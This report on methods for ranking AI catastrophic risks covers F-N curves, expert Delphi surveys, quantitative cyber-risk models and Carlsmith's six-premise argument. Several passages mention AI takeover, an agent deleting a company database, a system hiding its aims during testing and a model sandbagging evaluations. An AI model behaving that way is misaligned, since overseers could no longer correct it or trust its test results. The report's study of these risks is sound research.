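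A frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, applies Kaplan and Garrick's curve to deaths. For each number N, it shows the expected frequency of events that kill at least N people. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so an accident with ten deaths and a war with ten million fit on the same page. On linear axes, the area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per year. Krisper favours a similar method for any kind of loss, in which an organisation compares the curve with the losses it is willing to bear.

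Analysts can base much of the curve for plane crashes on records, but for AI catastrophes they have to rely on judgement, and a smooth line may look better founded than the guesses behind it. The curve also ends at extinction, or about 8 billion deaths, because it counts only people alive today and leaves out those who would have lived later.

The probability of existential catastrophe takes lost freedom and lost futures into account. But if a war kills a billion people and the survivors recover, this scale counts only whatever the war adds to the chance of a later existential catastrophe. The scale also treats extinction and a permanent dictatorship as equally bad, although many people would rather live under a dictator than see humanity end.

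### Ranking by deliberation

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes the Carnegie Mellon method, which doesn't require a common unit. Experts define the risks, choose the attributes that matter and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Other people, often members of the public, then use the sheets to rank the risks in structured exercises. The researchers developed the method with 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school.

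A sheet for a war over AI might give the expected deaths, the deaths in the worst plausible case, how many people would lose their political freedom and for how long, the chance of extinction, and the quality of the evidence. The sheet for misalignment would have the same headings. Participants could then see in which respects each risk is worse before deciding which to put first.

When 218 risk managers tried the method on the school, they ranked the risks both as wholes and by their separate attributes. The two sets of rankings agreed reasonably well, which suggests that the managers had fairly stable views of what made a risk worse. But school hazards are familiar and none could end civilization, so the trial is only weak evidence that people could rank AI catastrophes as consistently.

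Researchers have since applied the method to security. RAND's *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* covers terrorist attacks, disasters and accidents. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security compared cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species. Officials sought agreement on which threats stood out rather than on an exact order, and this more modest aim may be more realistic for AI.

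The result of any deliberation depends on the headings on the participants' sheets and on who takes part. If the sheets omit effects on later generations, participants may forget those effects, and later generations can't be there to object.

### The same forecasts on two scales

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of scale can change whether state competition or misalignment ranks as the greater risk. It covers one decade and counts each catastrophe once, by its final cause. State competition could lead to a war or a permanent world dictatorship under the winner of the race. The example assumes that humanity never recovers from one war in a hundred. Misalignment could lead to a takeover by an AI system that leaves most people alive but never gives back control.

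| Outcome | Chance in the decade | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance of a lost future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War over AI | 3% | 20 million | 600,000 | 0.03% |
| Dictatorship under the winner | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| State competition in total | | | 600,500 | 0.53% |
| Misaligned takeover | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 | 1% |

State competition is 60 times as large a risk as misalignment when measured by deaths this decade, but misalignment is almost twice as large when measured by lost future. So two ministers could accept every forecast in the table and still disagree about which danger to put first.

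The reversal depends on how and when the takeover happens. If it killed all 8 billion people, misalignment would account for 80 million expected deaths and rank first on both scales. State competition would then rank first on deaths only if the chance of such a takeover were below about 1 in 13,000. A takeover in the 2040s would add nothing to a count of deaths this decade.

State competition can rank above misalignment even for someone concerned with the long term. If the chance of a permanent dictatorship were 1 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, state competition would account for slightly more lost future than misalignment, at 1.03 per cent compared with 1 per cent.

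### How much is lost freedom worth?

To combine the two scales, an analyst has to say how many deaths are as bad as a permanently lost future. Saeri and colleagues had to make a similar judgement about dictatorship. They put authoritarian lock-in on the same level as 1 million deaths, but concede that it may be closer to 100 million. Adding a weight for lost futures to the invented example gives these totals, in deaths or their equivalent.

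| Weight given to a lost future | State competition | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 million deaths | 605,800 | 20,000 |
| 100 million deaths | 1,130,500 | 1,010,000 |
| 8 billion deaths | 43,000,500 | 80,010,000 |

In this example, misalignment ranks above state competition for anyone who gives a lost future more weight than about 126 million deaths. Below that weight, state competition ranks first.

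One way to weight lost freedom is to estimate how much worse it would make each life. If a world dictatorship took away a tenth of what makes life worth living for 8 billion people, the loss would equal 800 million lives. Each later generation would suffer a similar loss, so a mild tyranny that lasted a thousand years could outweigh a brutal one that fell after ten. Critics would say that governing people without their consent wrongs them even if they are content, and that a measure of wellbeing leaves out this wrong.

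The table gives permanent rule by a dictator and permanent rule by an AI system the same weight. Wisakanto and colleagues' scale for AI systems may imply a difference. Its examples of level 5 include unprecedented social control and oppression, while it puts an AI system that robustly disempowers humanity at level 6, though the oppression need not be permanent. One reason to think a human dictator would be less bad is that a human ruler would probably value some of the things other people value. Another is that dictators die and their regimes fall, but this reason is weaker if AI can do the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise turn against the regime.

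### People who are not yet born

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent any future people from being born. Philosophers disagree about how much the second loss matters. On one view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off, so extinction is about as bad as 8 billion deaths. On another, a future life counts as much as a present one, so most of the loss would be future lives.

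Discounting is a compromise between ignoring future people and counting them in full. It reduces the weight of a harm by a fixed percentage for every year until it happens. At a discount rate r, a harm of size x in t years has a present value of:

x / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, one death now counts as much as 19 deaths in 100 years or 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. The table below shows how discounting changes the loss from extinction if 100 million people would otherwise be born every year for a million years. The last column gives the chance of extinction that has the same expected loss as the example war, which has a 3 per cent chance of killing 20 million people, counting only the war's direct deaths.

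| Treatment of future people | Loss from extinction, in present lives | Chance of extinction that matches the war |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 8 billion | 1 in 13,000 |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 11 billion | 1 in 19,000 |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 108 billion | 1 in 180,000 |
| Counted in full | 100 trillion | 1 in 167 million |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a million years of future people count for less than the people alive now. With no discount, a 1-in-167-million chance of extinction is enough to match the war's expected direct deaths, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely. Counting future people in full would also raise the war's expected toll. In the example, the war has a 0.03 per cent chance of ending humanity's prospects. If that meant extinction, the expected loss of future lives would be 50,000 times the expected number of direct deaths.

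Money is usually discounted because a sum invested today will grow, so a smaller amount now can pay for a larger loss later. That reason does not apply to lives. A better reason for discounting future lives is that something else might end humanity first, in which case those people would never have existed anyway. If every later century carried the one-in-six existential risk that Toby Ord gives this one, humanity could expect to last about six centuries and the future would contain around 60 billion people, far short of 100 trillion. The argument that the far future outweighs everything else therefore depends on the world becoming much safer once the present dangers pass.

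### Harms with no exchange rate

Some harms may have no common scale. Suppose a minister cannot say whether a war with 20 million deaths is worse than a century of world dictatorship. If the two were equally bad, another thousand deaths would make the war worse. If the minister still cannot say which is worse after those deaths are added, the minister does not judge the original two to be equal. They may be incomparable, or there may be a right answer that the minister is not sure of.

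The minister can still make some progress by checking whether the ranking stays the same under every weight that seems reasonable. In the invented example, someone who thinks a permanently lost future is at least as bad as 200 million deaths can put misalignment first without choosing an exact figure. Someone who would accept any figure from 10 million to a billion can't rank the two risks on these forecasts. That person could still compare particular policies, since one that lowered both risks with few drawbacks would be better under any weight.

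### When is a risk too large to accept?

A ranking shows which risk is larger, but not whether either is small enough to accept. Tolerability thresholds address this. A common scheme in industrial safety has two limits. Above the upper limit, the operator has to reduce the risk or stop the activity. Between the limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonable, and below the lower limit, nothing more is necessary.

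On an F-N curve, each limit becomes a line, and the slope of that line is another value judgement. Suppose a regulator accepts one accident with at least ten deaths every thousand years. If the limit on frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the regulator would also accept one accident with at least a thousand deaths every 100,000 years. A regulator who thought one great disaster worse than many small accidents with the same total toll might draw a steeper line and accept such an accident only once in ten million years.

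Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks for managing risk would class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, said the same of nuclear power and aviation, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, which would be extraordinarily high for an accident with a million deaths. In the survey, however, a loss of $100 billion with no deaths could also count as a catastrophe, so a limit set in deaths does not apply directly. Saeri and colleagues treat 10 per cent as a reference point for comparing risks and note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below it.

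Whether a risk passes a threshold also depends on how the analyst divides up the risks. With a limit of 10 per cent, a 12 per cent risk fails, but the same risk passes if the analyst splits it into two categories of 6 per cent each. Adding the categories back together would give the wrong total if they overlapped. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the survey's probabilities into one figure for this reason.

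A threshold is most useful when the regulator can refuse the activity, as with a reactor that stays shut until it is safe. A government can refuse to run its own untested AI system, but it cannot stop a rival's programme by declaring the risk intolerable. Suppose its limit for any catastrophe is 1 per cent a decade. A fast national programme has a 4 per cent chance of a misalignment catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of war, while a slow one has a 2 per cent chance of each. Both exceed the limit, so the government has good reason to look for a better option, such as a slowdown that both states can verify. If the rival won't agree to one, the government still has to choose between two programmes it considers too dangerous.

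## What do experts say when they rate AI risks against each other?

A government that wants to know whether state competition or misalignment is the larger risk has no past catastrophes to count, so it may use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists. Saeri and colleagues used this method to have 272 experts from 37 countries rate 24 AI risks, including "competitive dynamics" (a race between developers or states) and misalignment (AI that pursues its own goals). Most earlier surveys asked about the danger from AI as a whole, so they could not show which risks worried respondents most.

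### Three rounds of questions

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and seeing others' reasons helps anyone who has misread a definition correct the mistake. The survey ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

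Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through a public form or professional networks. Almost half of those who named an employer worked at universities, while only nine people worked at leading AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe and 8 per cent from Asia, so the survey included few Asian views on any race between the United States and China.

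Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, according to MIT FutureTech, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. Ten points on "catastrophic" meant a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The levels covered ten areas of harm: physical injury, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

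The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues left these efforts vague because they feared details such as a spending figure would sway the answers. One expert may therefore have pictured an international agreement and another a few extra safety tests.

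### The five highest ratings

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI able to deceive, hack or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
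| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states racing, and so releasing unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to make or use weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | AI spreading errors without anyone intending it | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

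The ranking by mean severity is almost uninformative because only 0.05 points separate the top of the table from the bottom. False information would have tied for first place if each person who rated it had moved five of their 100 points up one severity level. Averaging is also flawed because it treats every step between severity levels as equal.

The chances of catastrophe differ more, but 17 or 18 per cent lies inside all five intervals. Each interval estimates how much the average might have changed with a different draw of similar experts. The panel may well think dangerous capabilities more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information, even though their intervals overlap, since the averages are almost nine points apart. There is much less reason to expect a repeat survey to put power centralization above competitive dynamics. The intervals also don't account for the possibility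 that the experts are all wrong in the same direction.

An average may also match almost no one's opinion. If eight experts gave a catastrophe a 2 per cent chance and two gave it 75 per cent, the mean would be 16.6 per cent, the same as the figure for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on "catastrophic", especially for risks without historical precedents, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization.

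### Competitive dynamics and misalignment

The experts put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 9 per cent with pragmatic mitigations, 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual. Their business-as-usual estimate was therefore about 17 per cent, almost the same as the 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics.

The top five nevertheless leaves out misalignment and includes false information, which experts thought less likely to cause a catastrophe. The five were chosen by average severity, which can be high because many experts expect a risk to do moderate harm. Someone mainly concerned with preventing catastrophes has reason to rank misalignment above false information and level with competitive dynamics.

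The two come apart slightly once mitigations are in place:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |

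On these figures, competition looks like the most tractable of the five. Saeri and colleagues are more cautious, and suggest that experts may think mitigations work better against some risks, that some measures may already be under way, or that a higher starting figure has further to fall. The last explanation cannot account for why competitive dynamics fell further than weapons and cyberattacks, which started higher. But the researchers did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the table is weak evidence about tractability.

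Another problem with the figure for competition is that the mitigation scenario assumes governments and organisations make an effort to reduce the risks. In a race, each competitor is afraid of being the only one to make that effort, so an expert who took the scenario literally was imagining a world in which part of the problem had already been solved. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (the study's website) points out that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, the world may still be at risk from countries that do not.

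One expert's comment suggests a possible reason for the optimism about competition. This expert thought AI developers could do a good deal to ease the race, for example by forming a mutual insurance company, setting minimum standards and policing one another through it, but was less certain about the international level. If many others reasoned this way, the fall to 7 per cent is due more to hopes about companies than to hopes about the United States and China.

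"Competitive dynamics" also differs from state competition. It covers companies as well as states, and its definition, which is about releasing unsafe systems, doesn't mention war or domination. Experts could have counted a war over AI under weapons and cyberattacks, and a dictatorship run by the winner under power centralization. Misalignment is also split across rows, because the definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from misaligned systems. So no single row shows how the panel rated either risk as a whole, and adding rows together would count some catastrophes twice.

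Some experts attributed the same catastrophe to more than one risk. One revised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading the other comments, reasoning that severe harms can often be traced to companies cutting corners on safety or rushing to release a product. A disaster with a misaligned system could therefore contribute to both the 16.6 per cent for competition and the 17 per cent for misalignment. Another expert, whose ratings went into the same averages, instead gave the lack of transparency in AI systems a low rating because its effects would already appear under other risks.

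For most of the 24 risks, the experts said that developers of general-purpose AI, and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them, were most responsible for prevention. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition can weaken both groups' efforts, which is another reason to worry about it. A developer that spends longer on safety falls behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

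### Different judges for different risks

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group judged each one. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Sixty-eight people claimed expertise in competitive dynamics and 125 in misalignment, and some claimed both.

This makes the comparison less fair than it looks. If specialists in competition tend to give higher probabilities to every kind of disaster than specialists in misalignment do, competition would score higher even if each specialist thought the two risks equally likely. A better test would use only the answers of people who rated both. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could try this.

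Specialists may also be unusually worried about their own field, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore the invitation. Such exaggeration would make the percentages too high, but it would change the ranking only if specialists in some fields exaggerated more than those in others.

For one question, all the experts saw all 24 risks, which avoided the problem of separate groups. They chose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5 per cent) and disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 per cent. Neither competitive dynamics nor misalignment was in the top five.

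The question has its own drawback, since people can be concerned about a risk for reasons other than its size. One expert chose the loss of human agency partly because they expected others to neglect it. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. Even so, almost three-quarters of the experts left the most popular answer out of their three choices, which makes it hard to claim that they agree on what to put first.

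### One threshold for many kinds of catastrophe

Several experts had trouble with a top level that puts $100 billion in losses alongside a million deaths. One noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose $100 billion in pay if they were out of work for a year. That loss would count as a catastrophe even if AI had made society as a whole better off.

The same expert asked where to put a loss of between $10 billion and $100 billion, which no level covered. The researchers had originally set the top threshold at $10 billion, but found in testing that some AI-related harms already cost more than that every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the next level down ending at $10 billion.

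A third difficulty was whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm that would not have happened without it. One expert gave the example of a statistical formula for kidney function that makes some patients look healthier than they are. Those patients are less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. But if the only alternative were an expensive test that their insurance would not cover, they might have missed the transplant anyway. Similarly, if two states used AI weapons in a war over territory that they would have fought even without AI, an expert could blame AI for all the deaths, for only the additional ones, or for none.

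The percentages for competition and misalignment are nearly equal, but they may refer to very different events. The 16.6 per cent for competition could be mostly the chance of large financial losses from software released in a hurry, and the 17 per cent for misalignment mostly the chance of mass death, or the other way round. A minister who cares chiefly about deaths would need separate figures for deaths, but the experts gave only one set of points for all ten areas of harm.

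### From single risks to a total

It is tempting to combine the 18 risks into one alarming number. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The 85 per cent figure assumes that the 18 risks are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 10 per cent. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

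The estimates do set a lower limit, however, because the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be smaller than the chance of the most likely one. If the panel's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is right, the chance that AI causes some catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual is more than one in five. The survey defines "catastrophe" broadly enough to include events that kill no one.

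### Why forecasters give much lower figures

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, which Saeri and colleagues put at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But those forecasters were asked about a catastrophe that kills at least about 800 million people, instead of one million.

How much of the gap this explains depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI disaster with at least a million deaths, close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. If disasters become four times rarer with every tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of one with at least 800 million deaths is about 0.36 per cent, near the top of the tournaments' range. For that chance to fall to 0.01 per cent, disasters would have to become about 14 times rarer with each tenfold increase. Nobody has the data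 to say which rate is right for AI. The panel's figure also includes catastrophes that cause financial losses but no deaths, so its implied chance of a million deaths must be lower than 20 per cent, which narrows the gap further.

The different thresholds may therefore explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be less well calibrated, meaning that events they rate 10 per cent likely may happen more or less often than that. They chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. A superforecaster's record is also of limited help here, since nobody has a record of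 predicting AI catastrophes.

For a closer comparison, the researchers checked their results against forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". They cite a question on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is a loose standard because it allows one figure to be almost ten times the other, so an expert estimate of 17 per cent would be consistent with a forecast of 2 per cent. Such agreement shows that the experts' estimates are not extremely far from the forecasts, but it can't establish that a risk exceeds 10 per cent, let alone that competition ranks above misalignment.

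Ratings also depend on the period they cover. Saeri and colleagues quote a roughly 3 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction this century, a figure from one of the tournaments. That is many times higher than the tournament figures for 2030, even though those were for a less extreme outcome, the deaths of 800 million people. These forecasters evidently placed most of the danger after 2030. A five-year survey leaves out that later danger. It probably leaves out more of the risk from misalignment than from competition, because companies and governments are already racing, whereas an AI system able to take over may not exist by 2030.

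The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks geoeconomic confrontation and adverse outcomes of AI in the same list, over two time horizons. Their positions are a poor guide to how experts would rate state competition over AI against misalignment, because states use tariffs and sanctions in disputes over many things besides AI, and AI can have bad outcomes that don't involve misalignment. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the items are.

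### What would change the experts' minds?

The Delphi study revealed disagreements but did not resolve them. As a next step, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with sceptics and worried experts on AI risk.

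The Delphi experts' comments on misalignment show a disagreement that such a collaboration would have to resolve. Some argued that AI systems have no goals of their own and that any harm comes from human values built into the model. Another replied that a programming agent might delete part of a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks. This expert thought the agent would be pursuing a goal that conflicted with its owner's, whatever one believes about machine minds. The disagreement is largely about what "goal" means, so the two sides could rate "AI pursuing its own goals" differently even if they agreed on how often agents will delete databases.

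Experts also disagree about what will happen. One expected AI systems by 2030 to complete jobs that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a sustained attack on vital infrastructure. This expert also thought that misalignment would probably go unnoticed at first. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, whose small misalignments would do economic and social damage. The first expert therefore has reason to put many points on "catastrophic", and the second to put more on the levels below it.

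Evidence could move these two closer together. They might agree, for example, to watch whether any developer discovers by 2028 that one of its systems has hidden its aims through months of testing. Each would write down beforehand how much a yes or a no would change their estimate. If both said "hardly at all", they would know that they disagree about something else, perhaps what a misaligned system could do once it escaped detection. People who disagree about state competition could do the same with a question such as whether the United States and China will agree on a limit to AI development that each can verify.

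## Can the probabilities be modelled instead of asked for?

When an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 17 per cent, other people can disagree but can't easily see where the estimate went wrong. A quantitative risk model instead calculates the risk from separate inputs, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Experts still have to estimate many of these inputs, but some come from records, and a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

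### How to build a model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method in six steps and took most of their examples from cyber attacks. They calculate the harm from each type of attack as:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. Existing lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep a few that have been common in the past or that AI seems likely to make worse.

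Next they break each scenario into steps that an expert can estimate, such as getting into a network, spreading through it and copying the files. Finer steps show where a defence would help most, but they can also make the estimate worse. An expert may know roughly how often government hackers break into networks without knowing how they do it, and a model that lists specific ways to break in will leave some out.

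The modellers then estimate, mostly from records of past attacks, the harm that would occur without AI. The effect of AI is the difference between this baseline and the harm with AI. To test their review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three.

The model accounts for AI capability using scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The researchers pick a benchmark that resembles a step of the attack, such as writing malware, and rank its tasks by difficulty. For each of about five tasks, from easy to hard, they ask experts how likely a criminal gang would be to write working malware with an AI system if that task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. The answers give a curve that can be used to estimate this probability for a new system from its benchmark score.

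The last step is to join the pieces in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with a box for each event or condition, and an arrow from one box to another if the first affects the probability of the second. The arrows matter because steps often succeed or fail together. Suppose an attacker has to break into a network and then spread through it, and each step works half the time. If the steps were independent, both would work 25 per cent of the time. But suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80 per cent of the time, while the others succeed 20 per cent of the time. Each step still works half the time overall, yet the chance that both work is higher:

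(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34

A network can include a box for skill, with arrows to both steps. It can also use the chance of each step given that the one before it succeeded.

Experts give a best guess and a range for each figure. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo sampling, produces a spread of possible totals. If the experts' ranges are right, the spread shows how likely the harm is to exceed any given amount.

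### Nine kinds of cyber attack

The same group, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, applied the method to crime and espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a leading cyber power stealing secrets. It measures all the harm in dollars.

In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms, steal their files, lock their computers and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out such attacks using software from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size and that 80 of those targeted firms of this size. About 32 of the 80 would both steal and lock files, and about 10 of the 32 would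 get in through software flaws. The researchers estimated that a gang would make 150 attempts a year based on its working capacity, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the steady income needed to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200.

Multiplying the two estimates gives the number of attempts by all such gangs:

| | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
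|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Product | 75 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The high product is 267 times the low one. Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, because if the two figures are independent, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that both are at or below their low values. Sampling avoids this. The range is still wide for a crime that police, insurers and security firms have studied for years, and it covers only the baseline without AI.

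The researchers used two benchmarks to estimate what AI adds. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 flaws from real software. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited, nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

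In seven of the nine scenarios, access to AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm. The largest increase was in fraudulent emails from amateurs. Systems able to solve every task on both benchmarks would raise the harm further. Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But some of the fall is an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed the very high values that had pulled up its average.

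Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, and their probabilities differed by less than 6 per cent on average. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human answers could imply an increase in total harm more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts' figures were also too low in the other eight scenarios, those results understate the effect of AI. The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

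The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is reasonable because nobody had seen such systems in use. The model also assumes that criminals can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their own methods. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. At this stage the model is more useful for finding where people disagree, for example about whether AI will bring in more attackers or make each attack more likely to work.

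### What AI can borrow from reactors and spacecraft

Engineers have used similar calculations, called probabilistic risk assessment, since the Apollo space programme. In a nuclear power station, they trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core, such as a pump failing and then its backup. They combine the failure rates of the parts and strengthen the plant where it helps most. Such calculations also allow American aviation rules to set numerical limits. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

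Wisakanto and colleagues had to adapt the approach for AI because an AI model doesn't have parts with known failure rates. It can also fail in a way that isn't on any diagram, for instance by meeting its objective in a way its designers never considered. They compare this with assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. This is why their risk matrix uses broad bands of likelihood.

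The main addition is a systematic search for scenarios. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, specialised knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of society it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest plausible level and hold the others fixed. For example, they might ask what a system could do if it planned much better but had no new tools. For each aspect, they consider the harm a system could cause by doing something well or by doing something badly, trace how that harm could spread, and write down the assumptions behind every step.

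This method covers far more than nine detailed cyber scenarios, but its answers are rougher. That seems acceptable for catastrophic risks, because a precise estimate of ransomware risk is little help to someone worried about a takeover. But carefully recording assumptions doesn't make up for missing data, and two assessors could follow every instruction and still choose bands that differ by a factor of a hundred.

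Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A regulator might require proof that a reactor can withstand a particular accident, however unlikely it is. AI developers can't yet offer such proof, because they train a model on data instead of designing its workings piece by piece. Assessments of AI risk therefore have to rely more on probability estimates than assessments of reactors do, even though the estimates for AI have less evidence behind them.

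### The missing parts

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover loss of control, since an AI takeover would have an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. But they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks, and a takeover has no baseline, because it can't happen without AI. The link to test results is also weaker, because a misaligned system might deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. The researchers point out that hidden or undetected abilities would make every model that uses the scores underestimate the risk at the same time, and that the probability of such abilities would outweigh any other input.

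War between states presents the opposite difficulty. Analysts can estimate a baseline from centuries of wars without AI, but no benchmark measures how likely a government is to attack a rival that is about to overtake it. They can put numbers on both risks, but have to use different methods for each.

### Six premises about misalignment

The best-known calculation of the risk from misalignment is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith set out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

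| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
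| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5 per cent, although Carlsmith thought four of the six premises more likely than not. It is also very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If each were ten percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6 per cent. If the first five were ten points higher and the last were 99 per cent, it would be 12.5 per cent, almost eight times as much. Many people would struggle to make distinctions this fine, such as whether they think the third premise is 40 or 50 per cent likely.

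When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he considered defensible, the result ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. His own estimate was 5 per cent when he circulated the report in 2021, and above 10 per cent by May 2022. Rapid progress in AI is a reason to raise the probability of the first premise, but raising it from 65 to 95 per cent increases the product only to 7.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement must be about whether the systems will seek power and whether people could stop them.

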